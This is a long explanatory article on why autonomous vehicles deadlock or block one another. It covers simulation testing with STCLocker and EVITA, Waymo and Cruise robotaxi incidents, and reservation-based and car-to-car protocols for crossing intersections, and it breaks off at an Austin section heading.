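The right-hand rule works for two cars on neighbouring roads because exactly one has the other on its right. It doesn't cover two cars facing each other, which can cross together if both are going straight. If one is turning left, it usually has to give way to the oncoming car. With a car on each of the four roads, the rule leaves them all waiting, as it does with robots. If all four stopped at the same time, they need another way to choose who goes first.

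Arrival order can also fail to settle who goes first if the cars' estimates of it disagree. Suppose each car estimates the time between the two arrivals with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If they stop at exactly the same moment, half the time their estimates disagree about who was first. This falls to 27% when the true gap is 0.2 seconds, 4% at 0.4 seconds and 0.3% at 0.6 seconds. Half of these disagreements make both cars go, because each calculates that it was first, and the other half make both wait, because each calculates that it was second.

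Treating close arrivals as ties doesn't remove the problem, because the cars then have to agree on whether they tied. Suppose the software applies the right-hand rule whenever the gap is under half a second, and A stops almost exactly half a second before B, the car on its right. If A measures 0.6 seconds and B measures 0.4, both cars go, A because it was first and B because it is on the right. If the measurements are swapped, both wait, A for the car on its right and B for the car that came first.

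### How STCLocker searches for deadlocks

Cheng and colleagues, whose tool STCLocker searches for deadlocks in simulation, give the example of two cars at an intersection, one going straight and the other turning left across its path. Each stops to let the other go first. If they are coming from opposite directions, the usual rule gives priority to the car going straight, so the turning car is right to wait, and the deadlock arises because the other car yields too.

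The tool infers from the cars' movements which car is waiting for which. If a car is moving slower than 0.01 metres per second, the tool treats it as stopped and extends its path with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from a series of measurements. In the left-turn example, the two extended paths cross at the same place and time, so the tool draws an arrow from each car to the other.

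Deadlocks are rare among randomly chosen scenarios, so the tool searches for them in a loop.

1. It takes a scenario from a stored collection. Each scenario specifies where the autonomous cars start, where they are going and when they set off.
2. It picks a place where routes cross and changes the start times so that cars arrive there together. If one car reached it after 12 seconds and another after 8, the first now sets off two seconds earlier and the second two seconds later.
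3. If no routes cross, the tool changes the routes instead. It sometimes does this in other scenarios too, more often when the conflicts between the cars are weak. It tries out several random routes for an additional car and adds the one that crosses the others most. The number of cars stays at about six or fewer.
4. It runs the new scenario in a simulator. If the wait-for graph contains a loop, it records a deadlock. Otherwise, it gives the scenario a score and stores it for further changes if the score is lower than that of the scenario it came from.

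The score depends equally on how often the cars' paths cross and how closely two cars compete for the same place. The tool measures this competition by adding the gap between their arrivals in seconds to their speeds in metres per second. Two cars that arrive four seconds apart at 1 and 2 metres per second get 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. If they arrive together at those speeds, they get 3. The tool scales this sum to between 0 and 1, and a lower value means closer competition. Adding seconds to speeds has no physical meaning, but it works as a rough way to rank scenarios.

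### What the 188.2 deadlocks are

Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Roach is a neural network that turns a description of the surroundings directly into driving commands. OpenCDA has separate modules for tasks such as planning and control, and its cars can communicate and drive in coordinated groups. In each scenario, all the autonomous cars ran the same system.

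The researchers compared STCLocker with random scenarios and with DoppelTest, an older tool that also runs several copies of a driving system but is mainly used to find safety violations. All three methods used the same deadlock detector. The table gives the average number of deadlocks per two-hour run, summed over four road layouts. "Confirmed" means a human reviewer watched the recording and agreed that it showed a deadlock.

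| Driving system | Search method | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker found 188.2 deadlock scenarios in 16 hours of testing, two hours for each combination of driving system and road layout. DoppelTest, the better of the other two methods overall, found 58.8. Each count is an average over five runs. The reviewers confirmed 94.6 of STCLocker's deadlocks and 34.2 of DoppelTest's, which reduces STCLocker's lead from 3.2 times as many to 2.8.

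STCLocker's lead depends heavily on the driving system. With Roach, it found more than eight times as many confirmed deadlocks as random scenarios produced. With OpenCDA, it found only 65% more than DoppelTest, because OpenCDA's cars blocked each other often enough that a less specialised search also found many cases.

OpenCDA had nearly twice as many flagged deadlocks as Roach, but the confirmed counts hardly differ, at 48.2 and 46.4, and neither system does better everywhere. The difference in flagged deadlocks suggests that communication made matters worse. Cheng and colleagues' possible explanation is that OpenCDA's cooperation follows fixed rules, which may not suit unfamiliar situations and may be sensitive to the order in which the cars decide.

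| Road layout | Roach, flagged | Roach, confirmed | OpenCDA, flagged | OpenCDA, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way intersection | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| T-junction | 24.2 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| Roundabout | 11.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Highway merge | 15.6 | 10.4 | 50.6 | 19.6 |

After review, OpenCDA had more deadlocks than Roach at the four-way intersection and the highway merge, but fewer at the T-junction and the roundabout. Most of the apparent difference between the systems therefore comes from false alarms. Even a clear difference would not show the effect of communication, because the two systems differ in almost every other respect. Measuring that effect would require running OpenCDA with and without its messages. However, OpenCDA still had deadlocks even though its vehicles could communicate.

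In one of OpenCDA's deadlocks, a car on a highway slowed down to join a group led by another car. The leader slowed down at the same time to avoid the joining car, and both stopped. In one of Roach's deadlocks, a car turning right and another going straight both stopped as they approached the same point.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the numbers for the roundabout are low because roundabouts were unfamiliar to both systems, so cars had safety problems or got stuck by themselves before a deadlock could form. The low numbers therefore don't necessarily mean that the cars coordinated well there.

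When the researchers stopped the tool from adjusting start times, it flagged 43% fewer deadlocks with Roach and 19% fewer with OpenCDA. This fits the yielding game, in which cars that reach the conflict zone at clearly different times can easily settle who goes first. These counts are unreviewed, so false alarms may account for part of the drop.

### Why the counts are not rates on the road

STCLocker took an average of 71 seconds to create and run a scenario, or about 100 scenarios in two hours and 800 across the eight combinations of system and layout. By this estimate, roughly 12% of its scenarios were confirmed deadlocks, compared with about 3% of random scenarios. Neither percentage applies to real streets, because STCLocker is designed to bring cars into conflict, and even the random scenarios put several autonomous cars on a small piece of road much more often than ordinary traffic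 does.

Roach and OpenCDA are research software, and commercial robotaxis may have extra rules for getting out of a standoff. Cheng and colleagues gave the cars perfect information about their surroundings to test only their decisions. Real sensor errors could prevent some deadlocks by making the cars behave slightly differently from one another, and could cause others by making them disagree about which arrived first. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

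Later tests with several copies of one driving system have focused on crashes. In an example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), a car safely avoided a pre-programmed vehicle but collided with a second autonomous car that had the same start and destination as that vehicle. The paper's tool, EVITA, searches for scenarios in which as few cars as possible make each other change their plans in many different ways.

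Cavaleri and colleagues tested Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, that has one intersection with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Tests with EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, while tests with DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. The researchers attribute the collisions to failed overtaking, so they are little evidence about two cars starting at the same time at a stop line. The EVITA tests also found cars that violated stop signs, and arrival order can't determine who goes first if a car doesn't stop. The study didn't count deadlocks, and two cars waiting for each other would stay there until the simulation ran out of time.

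Deadlocks are also missing from the 12 questions about testing driving systems that practitioners at one automotive company proposed and rated for *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026). The only question about multi-agent driving, on how much testing is enough, shared the lowest rating, 2.8 out of 5. The two top-rated questions, at 4.4, concern end-to-end systems, which rely on a trained model instead of separate modules. The review includes the paper on STCLocker, but as one of 16 on ways to test such systems.

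## Robotaxis of one company blocking and honking at each other

The best-known incidents of one company's robotaxis (driverless taxis) getting in each other's way on real streets involve Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. The public usually has only a resident's video and a short company statement to go on. Researchers can replay a simulated deadlock and follow every car in it, but none of the accounts of these incidents includes vehicle logs. The mechanism in each case therefore has to be inferred, and some of these inferences are much better supported than others.

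### The honking depot in San Francisco, 2024

In late July 2024, Waymo began parking cars between rides in a lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, next to apartment buildings. The empty cars were soon honking at each other at all hours. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the start of the problem to 28 July. Just Auto relayed a neighbour's account that the honking was worst during the evening rush hour and around 4 a.m., when the cars seemed to be leaving to charge.

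Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived next door, pointed two cameras at the lot and streamed the video online around the clock, so this case is unusually well documented. She noticed that the honking got worse when cars bunched up in the lot or queued back into the street. Futurism's *Incessant Honking* describes footage in which some cars pull into spaces and others pull out while more try to get past, all slowing to a crawl.

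Waymo told CBS News (*Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*) that it had recently added a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which made a car honk if another car reversed too close to it. Waymo said the feature had worked well in the city, but the company hadn't expected it to go off so often in its own lots.

Cars seldom reverse towards other cars on the street, but in a crowded lot many have to reverse to get into or out of their spaces. If 25 cars leave to charge at about the same time and each backs out close to two others, that could produce 50 honks within minutes, even though the honking feature works as designed in every car. A test with a single Waymo in ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem.

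The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, published on 18 August 2024, describes what happened after Waymo updated the software. On the first night, several cars missed the entrance to the lot, for unclear reasons, and drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, where they got backed up and started honking. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars, and a couple of quiet days followed. Then so many cars returned at once that a queue formed in the street. When one car reversed, the car behind it honked and reversed too, which set off the next one, and so on down the line.

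The following Monday, Waymo's director of product and operations, Vishay Nihalani, apologised on Tung's video stream. He explained that the horn was meant to reduce collisions, including those in which the Waymo would not be at fault (Pena, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, 2024). Waymo had by then made a second software change, and Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reported that all the taxis had it.

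The cars in the lot got in each other's way for a while but eventually parked and left, so the incident was neither a deadlock nor a livelock. The honking did not contribute to the delays, since the horn sounded whenever a reversing car came too close, whether or not any car was stuck. The mistake was to use a signal designed for people on machines. A horn helps when a distracted driver is backing up without looking. Waymo's website, quoted by NewsNation, describes its cars as able to see in all directions and immune to distraction, so a reversing Waymo should already have detected the car behind it. Nihalani conceded, according to Digital Trends, that one autonomous car has no good reason to honk at another in a parking lot.

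The chain reaction in the queue comes closer to a livelock, because the cars' movements triggered one another. It would have been a livelock if the cars had repeatedly closed up and the front car had reversed each time. The Verge describes only one wave of reversing and doesn't explain how it ended.

Waymo hasn't explained in detail what the two updates changed. The Verge's reporter inferred that the first applied only inside the lot, which would explain why cars waiting in the street could still honk. That inference also fits a remark in Pena's report that Waymo "would love to have" a feature that identifies other Waymo vehicles. If the cars couldn't recognise one another, the simplest remedy was to silence the horn in certain places.

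### Three Waymos on a dead-end street, December 2025

On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a residential dead-end street in San Francisco. A TikTok video of them had more than 3 million views within days. In the video, two of the cars are stopped in the middle of the street and seem to have hit each other, while a third, coming downhill, can't get through. A man who has come out of his garage calls it a "Waymo standoff" and says he is just trying to leave.

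According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn and that all the cars were empty. A second clip shows a Waymo employee attending to the cars, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025).

Most likely, the two cars that touched had stalled and the third was queued behind them. A driverless car that has just touched another vehicle may well stop until somebody has checked it. If both cars did that, neither was waiting for the other to move. The third car was waiting for both of them, but it could not have freed them by reversing because they weren't waiting for it.

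A deadlock is also possible. A car halfway through a multi-point turn sits sideways across the street and needs space in front and behind to finish. If a second car comes too close, it takes up some of that space and can't drive on until the first has turned, so both are stuck unless one backs away. The deadlock could have happened before the contact, if the cars then crept into each other, or after it. Waymo's brief statement doesn't establish whether there was a deadlock, whether one car or both were turning, or why several empty Waymos were on a dead-end street.

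A multi-point turn involves reversing, so this may have been the kind of collision the horn feature was meant to prevent. But a horn can only prevent a collision if the reversing driver responds, and here that driver would have been another copy of the same software. The reports don't mention whether either car honked.

### Two Waymos at a junction in Miami Beach

Some standoffs end without any visible help. Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video of two Waymos stopped at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road in Miami Beach. The person filming says that both are trying to turn and can't figure it out, while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one car turns right, and bystanders cheer. The newspaper published its report after Waymo opened its South Florida service in January 2026, but could not establish when the standoff happened. Waymo did not immediately reply to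 the newspaper's questions.

This looks like the yielding game with both cars waiting. Since one did go, the two may never have been in a deadlock in the strict sense. A timer may have run out, or one car's software may have detected a small difference between their positions. A person at Waymo may also have responded to a request from one of the cars for remote assistance, in which case outside help did end the standoff. Or neither car may have been waiting for the other, and the one turning right may have been waiting for a pedestrian or a gap in traffic that the camera didn't capture.

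The length of the video doesn't show how long these hesitations usually last. Suppose two cars use the random rule from the yielding game and each has a 10% chance of starting in any half-second. Both would still be waiting after ten seconds in 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5%, of meetings. Most meetings would end within a few seconds and nobody would film them, but a large fleet would still produce some long waits, which are the ones people film and post online.

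Another case looked similar but lasted much longer. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction and finally called the police. The cause is unknown, but a stall seems more likely than a deadlock, because two cars facing the same direction at a traffic light aren't normally in each other's way.

### Twenty Cruise cars in Austin, September 2023

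About 20 Cruise cars clogged San Gabriel Street in Austin, Texas, one weekend in September 2023. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* describes pictures of them crawling along with their hazard lights on. Some had turned around and were facing the others.

Cruise blamed heavy foot and vehicle traffic and said its cars were designed to be cautious around pedestrians, but the footage shows few people near the cars. Cruise also said that the cars eventually left on their own, but that its technicians were able to address the problem. Someone at the scene reported that Cruise workers were trying to operate the cars by remote control. These statements are compatible if the cars drove themselves away after staff intervened, but then the incident is not evidence that the fleet could resolve the standoff without human help.

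Gridlock is the best description because the cars were still creeping forward, so at least some weren't completely stuck. Where two cars faced each other without room to pass, they were in the same position as cars A and B on the one-lane street, except that the queues behind them would have made it harder to reverse. To turn round, a car in the queue would have needed space that its neighbours occupied.

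Pedestrians may still have started the jam. Bystanders filmed only part of it, and a crowd could have stopped the first few cars and then dispersed. A car that froze, as robots can in a crowd, would have held up those behind it. But a crowd doesn't explain why about 20 cars from one company were on the same street.

### Why the cars gather in one place

Cars of one fleet often meet, and so can block each other, because they share destinations as well as software. On the Tuesday after the dead-end incident, one Waymo had trouble getting into a garage in San Francisco's South of Market district, and several Waymos stopped traffic in both directions. A man there told KTVU that the cars were stuck on all three floors of the garage and that people could lose 10 to 15 minutes. Cars that work the same hours may also need to charge at around the same time, so they tend to reach the same entrance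 together.

*LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports complaints from people in the Westchester district that Waymos park on their blocks at all hours, turning quiet streets into staging areas. Waymo has confirmed that it positions cars in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, but it hasn't published how it chooses the spots. Sending each idle car to the district with the highest forecast demand would be enough to cause crowding. If the forecast were ten ride requests in one district and four in another, all 50 idle cars in a fleet would go to the first. A dispatcher that assigned the cars jointly could divide them in proportion to the forecasts, with 36 in the first district and 14 in the second.

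Shared routing can send a company's cars down the same small street, as on Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in north-west Atlanta. In May 2026, a resident told WSB-TV that about 50 Waymos had come through between 6 and 7 a.m. the day before. The empty cars drove in, turned round in the cul-de-sac and drove out again. Neighbours had been seeing Waymos for about two months, but the large groups had appeared only in the previous couple of weeks.

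Waymo replied that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". Its statement to FOX 5 Atlanta for *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* added that it had done so with its fleet partner. Waymo did not disclose what the behaviour was or how many cars were involved. The count of 50 cars is one resident's estimate, while the videos seen by FOX 5 show more than a dozen.

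Robotaxis running identical software are more likely than human drivers to crowd into the same street by mistake. Suppose 50 human drivers pass the end of a street, and each has an independent 2% chance of turning into it by mistake. On average one does, and the chance that eight or more do is less than one in 100,000. Now suppose 50 robotaxis use the same map and route planner, and there is a 2% chance that the map contains an error that sends them into the street. The average is still one car, but there is a 98% chance that none turns in and a 2% chance that all 50 do.

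The Waymos on Battleview Drive also got stuck. A resident put a child-safety sign in the road, which kept them out of the cul-de-sac where they had been turning. At one point, the resident said, eight of them were stuck trying to turn round. A small obstacle can quickly fill a street when cars keep coming, because the average number of cars in the street equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays. If 50 cars an hour each need two minutes to drive in, turn and leave, the street holds an average of 50 × 2/60, or about 1.7 cars. If the sign raises that to ten minutes, the average is about 8.3. Both durations are guesses. The cars may also have blocked one another, since those at the front had to get out past those still driving in, but the resident's description isn't detailed enough to tell.

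Residents have made similar complaints since at least 2021. *Waymo's autonomous vehicles keep getting stuck in a dead-end street* (Hawkins, 2021) reports that residents of a quiet dead-end street in San Francisco counted up to 50 Waymos on some days. In Palo Alto, California, a resident quoted in Mountain View Voice's *Nobody asked for this* (2025) supported the testing and was used to several Waymos an hour, but he complained to the city council when the traffic on his street increased.

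A larger fleet creates more opportunities for such meetings. Waymo's paid trips rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to over 500,000 two years later. If ten times as many cars shared the same streets, about a hundred times as many pairs could meet. The real increase must be smaller because Waymo has also expanded into new areas. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars are in 15 US cities.

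Shared rules can hold up a line of cars even without a routing mistake. In November 2026, a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. At about 7 metres of road per car, the queue would have been roughly 160 metres long. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, thinks that the van had double-parked and that the Waymos would not cross a double solid line to pass it. This explanation is his interpretation of the video, without a statement from Waymo. If he is right, there was no deadlock, because the wait-for graph had no cycle and every car was ultimately waiting for the van. One of 23 human drivers would probably have crossed the line eventually, and others would have followed.

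### Does the common owner coordinate its cars?

A company that owns every car in a queue could in principle plan their movements together, as a warehouse operator does with its robots. Waymo has described central control over where its cars go, but its public statements suggest that each car decides for itself how to drive.

In a 2026 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that none of the real-time computing for driving happens on the company's remote computers. Some other tasks can run there, but the car doesn't depend on them. He gave the example of a cabin check after a ride, which can lead Waymo to send a dirty car to a depot. This design has a safety advantage, because a car that loses its data connection in traffic can still steer and brake.

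Dolgov's answer doesn't rule out direct messages between nearby cars. Pena's August 2024 report is better evidence against them, because cars that exchanged positions and intentions would have had little need for a new feature to identify other Waymos. Waymo may have added direct messaging since then. Cruise didn't mention any coordination between its cars in its statement about Austin.

The cars do share information on a slower timescale. Waymo wrote in a 2023 blog post that its driving system learns from events on the road across the whole fleet. This improves later versions of the software, but it doesn't help two cars decide which should reverse now. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KTVU that engineers can also fix a fault and immediately update every car. Waymo says on its help page that it considers traffic and construction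 when choosing routes. That makes it harder to understand why 23 cars joined the queue on Brannan Street, though the queue may have formed before the routing data reflected it.

Better central routing could prevent many of these jams without controlling any car's steering or brakes. Waymo stopped its cars from entering the cul-de-sac in San Francisco by closing it to the whole fleet. It could instead limit how many of its cars can be on each small street at once, as zone control does for each part of a warehouse floor. With a limit of two, a third Waymo heading for Battleview Drive would have waited on a wider road or taken another route. This would not have needed split-second communication, since the cars could have requested clearance minutes ahead.

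The meeting in Miami Beach would have needed a different remedy, because two cars are enough for a standoff. Every car in a fleet can have its own number, and a rule that the lower number goes first would break any tie between two Waymos, even a perfectly symmetrical one. Each car would have to identify the other as a Waymo, get its number, and confirm that both were applying the rule to the same conflict.

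## Agreeing on a crossing order by radio

Cars that can exchange messages can agree on a crossing order before they reach the junction, instead of guessing from each other's movements who will go first. They can do this through a controller at the junction or directly with one another. Messages alone don't guarantee agreement, since OpenCDA's cars exchanged them and still blocked one another in simulation. The outcome also depends on the rule the cars or controller use to turn messages into an order, and on what the cars do when a message doesn't arrive.

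### Reserving a path through the junction

In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed a system in which a controller at the junction takes bookings from vehicles. They compare it to booking a hotel room.

1. An approaching car sends the controller its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it wants to go.
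2. The controller divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's drive across them.
3. If every tile is free at the moments when the car would be on it, the controller reserves those tiles for those moments and tells the car how to accelerate while crossing. If another car has already reserved one of the tiles for the same moment, the controller refuses.
4. A refused car slows down and asks again. It may not enter without a reservation.

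Two cars can cross together if they never need the same tile at the same time. Each car must reserve its whole path before it enters, so it won't stop halfway to wait for another tile if every car keeps to its reservation. Reserving everything in advance is an old remedy for hold and wait, applied here to small tiles of road for fractions of a second.

The controller serves requests in the order they arrive. In a simulated junction with three lanes in each direction, the average delay under this first-come-first-served rule was at most 0.35 seconds. With a simulated stop sign, the average delay was about three seconds above the optimum even in light traffic. Most later research on such controllers has kept this rule, according to the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), although some researchers have tried serving the longest queue first or auctioning the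 slots.

### When the car at the front is refused

Granting reservations first come, first served can hold up a whole lane. Suppose car F is approaching a junction ahead of car G. At second 5, F requests entry at second 8, but a car on the cross street has already reserved the tiles F needs, so the controller rejects the request and F slows down. G then requests entry at second 10, when the junction is free, and gets a reservation even though F is still in front of it.

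F sends another request. At its lower speed, it would enter at second 9 and still be crossing at second 10, when the tiles are reserved for G, so the controller rejects this request too. G can't use its reservation because F is in front of it, so each is waiting for the other.

The loop breaks when G calculates that it will miss its slot and cancels its reservation. But by then another car further back may have reserved the next slot, and F is refused again. Dresner and Stone found that all the cars eventually got through, but the front car could be refused many times first. In their early simulations, a congested lane stayed congested even after cars stopped arriving in it. This resembles a livelock more than a deadlock, because the reservations keep changing while the lane barely moves.

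The cars don't report their positions, so the controller can't simply serve the front car first. Instead, it estimates each car's distance by multiplying the car's expected arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. When the controller refuses a car, it also refuses every car in that lane with a larger estimated distance, until it grants a request from that lane. If F expected to arrive at 10 metres per second, its estimated distance at its first request is 10 × (8 − 5) = 30 metres. If G asks at second 6 to arrive at second 10 at the same speed, its estimated distance is 40 metres. The controller therefore refuses G, and F no longer has to compete with the cars behind it.

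An earlier version of the controller had a worse fault because it made each car cross at constant speed. A car that had slowed down after a refusal therefore crossed slowly. A car that needs 25 metres to clear the junction takes one second at 25 metres per second but five seconds at 5. The slow car kept its tiles for longer, which made the next car more likely to be refused and slow down too. In heavy traffic with a coarse grid, the cars became slower and slower until the junction deadlocked. Dresner and Stone fixed this by letting cars accelerate while crossing.

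### Crossing without a controller

A controller at every small junction would be expensive, so VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, had the cars broadcast claims to each other instead. A claim gives the car's lane, its turn, the times at which it will enter and leave, and whether it has already stopped at the junction. A car may not enter while another car's claim outranks its own.

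Stopped cars have priority over moving ones. If two moving cars have conflicting claims, the one that will leave the junction earlier has priority. If both have stopped, priority goes to the car on the right, or, if neither is on the other's right, to the one that isn't turning. When four stopped cars each have another on their right, the right-hand rule can't decide between them, so the car with the lowest vehicle identification number goes first. In simulation the method handled up to about 0.7 cars per second, twice as many as a four-way stop. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes later car-to-car protocols, with a proof that cars can't deadlock inside the junction.

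In the method that Varma and colleagues published in April 2026, each car has an opinion between 0 and 1, where 0 means yielding, 1 means going and 0.5 is neutral. When the car comes within 5 metres of the junction's centre, it broadcasts its arrival time and tests whether it can cross. If its distance from the centre is *d* and the speed limit for its manoeuvre is *v*, it expects to occupy the junction from

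*d*/*v* to (*d* + 14.5)/*v*

seconds from now. The 14.5 metres are the width of the zone plus the length of the car. The car commits to GO if this period overlaps by less than 0.6 seconds with that of every car that has already committed to GO on a crossing path. Otherwise it commits to YIELD. Cars heading for the same exit lane use a different test, with a margin of 1.5 seconds at the point where they merge.

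Suppose a car going straight, with a limit of 11.1 metres per second, reaches the 5-metre line at time 0. It expects to occupy the junction from 0.45 to 1.76 seconds and commits to GO. An oncoming car that wants to turn left, with a limit of 8 metres per second, reaches its own line half a second later. It would occupy the junction from 1.13 to 2.94 seconds. The overlap is 0.63 seconds, so it yields. If it had arrived a tenth of a second later, the overlap would have been 0.53 seconds and it would have gone. (A short overlap doesn't have to mean a crash, because the period covers the whole junction and not just the spot where the paths cross.)

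Each car broadcasts its commitment. A GO pushes the opinions of cars on conflicting paths towards 0, and a YIELD pushes them towards 1. Cars that haven't committed have no influence, so two undecided cars can't keep changing each other's opinions. Until a car commits, its opinion affects how fast it approaches, but its commitment depends only on arrival order and the feasibility test. A car that has committed to GO stays committed until it leaves the junction, while a car that has yielded starts negotiating again once the conflicting car has left.

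Varma and colleagues report three simulated scenarios, each with four cars arriving from four different roads. The table shows when the last car left the junction.

| Scenario | First come, first served | GO and YIELD commitments |
|---|---|---|
| All four cars turn left | 22.20 s | 22.25 s |
| Two turn left, two turn right | 17.09 s | 17.20 s |
| The same, but one right-turning car starts a metre closer | 17.09 s | 12.50 s |

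The paper's abstract is the source of the earlier claim that the last car gets through sooner whenever paths conflict, but these figures support it in only one of three scenarios. The new method was marginally slower in the other two. In the scenario where it was faster, it saved 27% because a right-turning car used a gap while one left-turning car yielded to the other.

Moving one car's starting position by one metre determined whether the method saved nearly five seconds or no time at all. Varma and colleagues say they simulated all 81 combinations of turns and improved on first-come-first-served order in every case, but they give times for only these three. The results do show that cars can match a central queue without a controller, at least when the radio works perfectly and every car takes part.

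### Model cars on a figure-eight track

Physical trials of such methods are rare. Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, note that earlier field trials typically involved two or three vehicles and a single crossing. Their own trial, presented in June 2026, used four model cars, each half a metre long, that drove repeatedly around a figure-eight track. Two always went straight at the crossing, one always turned left and one always turned right. A laptop served as the controller.

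Each lane had a *negotiation zone*, a two-metre stretch before the crossing, and the crossing was divided into four conflict zones, each 0.9 metres square. On entering the negotiation zone, a car proposed a path and a speed. The controller compared this with its existing reservations and sent back the times when the car could enter and leave each conflict zone. If the proposal didn't fit, the car worked out a later one and tried again. The controller could only delay a car's crossing, so the car and controller couldn't alternate forever between the same proposals.

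Cars negotiated one at a time, in order of arrival. This also avoided the problem between F and G, because a car couldn't reserve a slot before the car in front of it had one.

At the top speed of 1 metre per second, a car had about two seconds to finish negotiating. If it left the zone without an agreement, or would have had to cross too slowly, the system switched to a *backup mode*. In the full design, the cars then follow ordinary right-of-way rules, but in the trial they all stopped.

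The four cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, until their batteries were empty. Backup mode was rare in long runs and usually began because one car's battery had run down. Farina and colleagues don't report how long the cars took to cross or compare them with cars obeying a traffic light or stop sign. The trial is evidence that the system works reliably with four small cars on a known track, but it doesn't show whether the system saves time.

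### Lost messages and cars that don't take part

In Dresner and Stone's system, a lost message can delay a car but can't cause a crash. A car acts as if it has no reservation until it receives the controller's confirmation, and if its request or the reply gets lost, it asks again. The controller acts as if every confirmation has arrived, so it may keep tiles free for a car that hasn't received the confirmation. If the controller's radio fails completely, no car may enter the junction, which would stall traffic at every entrance but wouldn't be a deadlock.

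Human drivers can't request reservations. Dresner and Stone acknowledge that under the pure first-come-first-served system, the lights would stay red for human drivers and leave them stuck indefinitely. Their remedy gives each lane or direction a green light in turn and, while the light is green, keeps clear the tiles that a human driver might use. Driverless cars can still cross on red if they have a reservation. When only 5% of the cars have human drivers and each lane gets its own green phase, those drivers wait much longer than average.

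A car that breaks down inside the junction is more dangerous. Cars in this system normally ignore what their sensors detect there, because the controller plans crossings so tight that they look like imminent collisions. Dresner and Stone simulated a car that suddenly stopped in a junction with six lanes in each direction. When the controller didn't react, more than 70 cars crashed. When it stopped granting reservations and broadcast an emergency message, an average of one or two cars crashed. The second result assumes that the controller learned of the crash immediately.

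Without a controller, a missing message can be harder to notice. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues have each car repeat its claim continually, starting at least 0.4 seconds before it enters the intersection. They expected occasional losses to cause only delay, but left testing communication failures and extending the method to human drivers for later work.

Varma and colleagues also leave mixed traffic for later work and report no tests with lost messages. Judging by their rules, a car that never receives another's GO may find its own crossing feasible and commit as well. Close to the centre, a committed car no longer slows for cars on crossing paths, so only a separate emergency brake would prevent a crash. A lost message may also leave a yielding car waiting at an empty junction because it doesn't learn that the other car has left.

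The model cars' backup mode avoids the first of these dangers by stopping every car, so one flat battery stops all four. Going back to right-of-way rules would keep traffic moving but bring back the ties those rules don't settle.

*Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) presents a method designed for unreliable radio. It works without a central controller and tolerates an unknown number of communication failures. According to the paper's analysis, cars stay safe and keep making progress in all realistic situations, and crossing takes only slightly longer even when many failures happen together.

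### What robotaxis exchange today

Robotaxis from different companies apparently don't exchange any such messages. Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla all carry passengers in Austin. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a late-October article on a Chinese technology site, each company's cars rely on their own sensors and software and can't communicate or coordinate with the others at all. This is weak evidence, because the article doesn't quote any of the three companies. The claim is at least consistent with Waymo's 2024 remark that it would love a feature for recognising even its own cars.

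The companies also lack a finished common format. Farina and colleagues report that Europe's standard messages for coordinating manoeuvres are still in preparation, so their model cars used custom messages. To cross without a controller, cars would need more than a shared format. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues point out that all the cars must also agree on which paths through a junction are safe to use at the same time. If one company's map marks two turns as compatible and another's doesn't, their cars can receive every message correctly and still disagree about whether anyone has to wait.

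## Meetings between vehicles from different makers

Robotaxis from different companies apparently exchange no messages, so each has to predict what the other will do from its movements. No common owner can give both cars the same tie-breaking rule or send one down another street. In Austin, Texas, where several companies run cars on the same streets, bystanders and passengers have filmed some of these encounters.

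### Three robotaxis on one Austin street, October 2026

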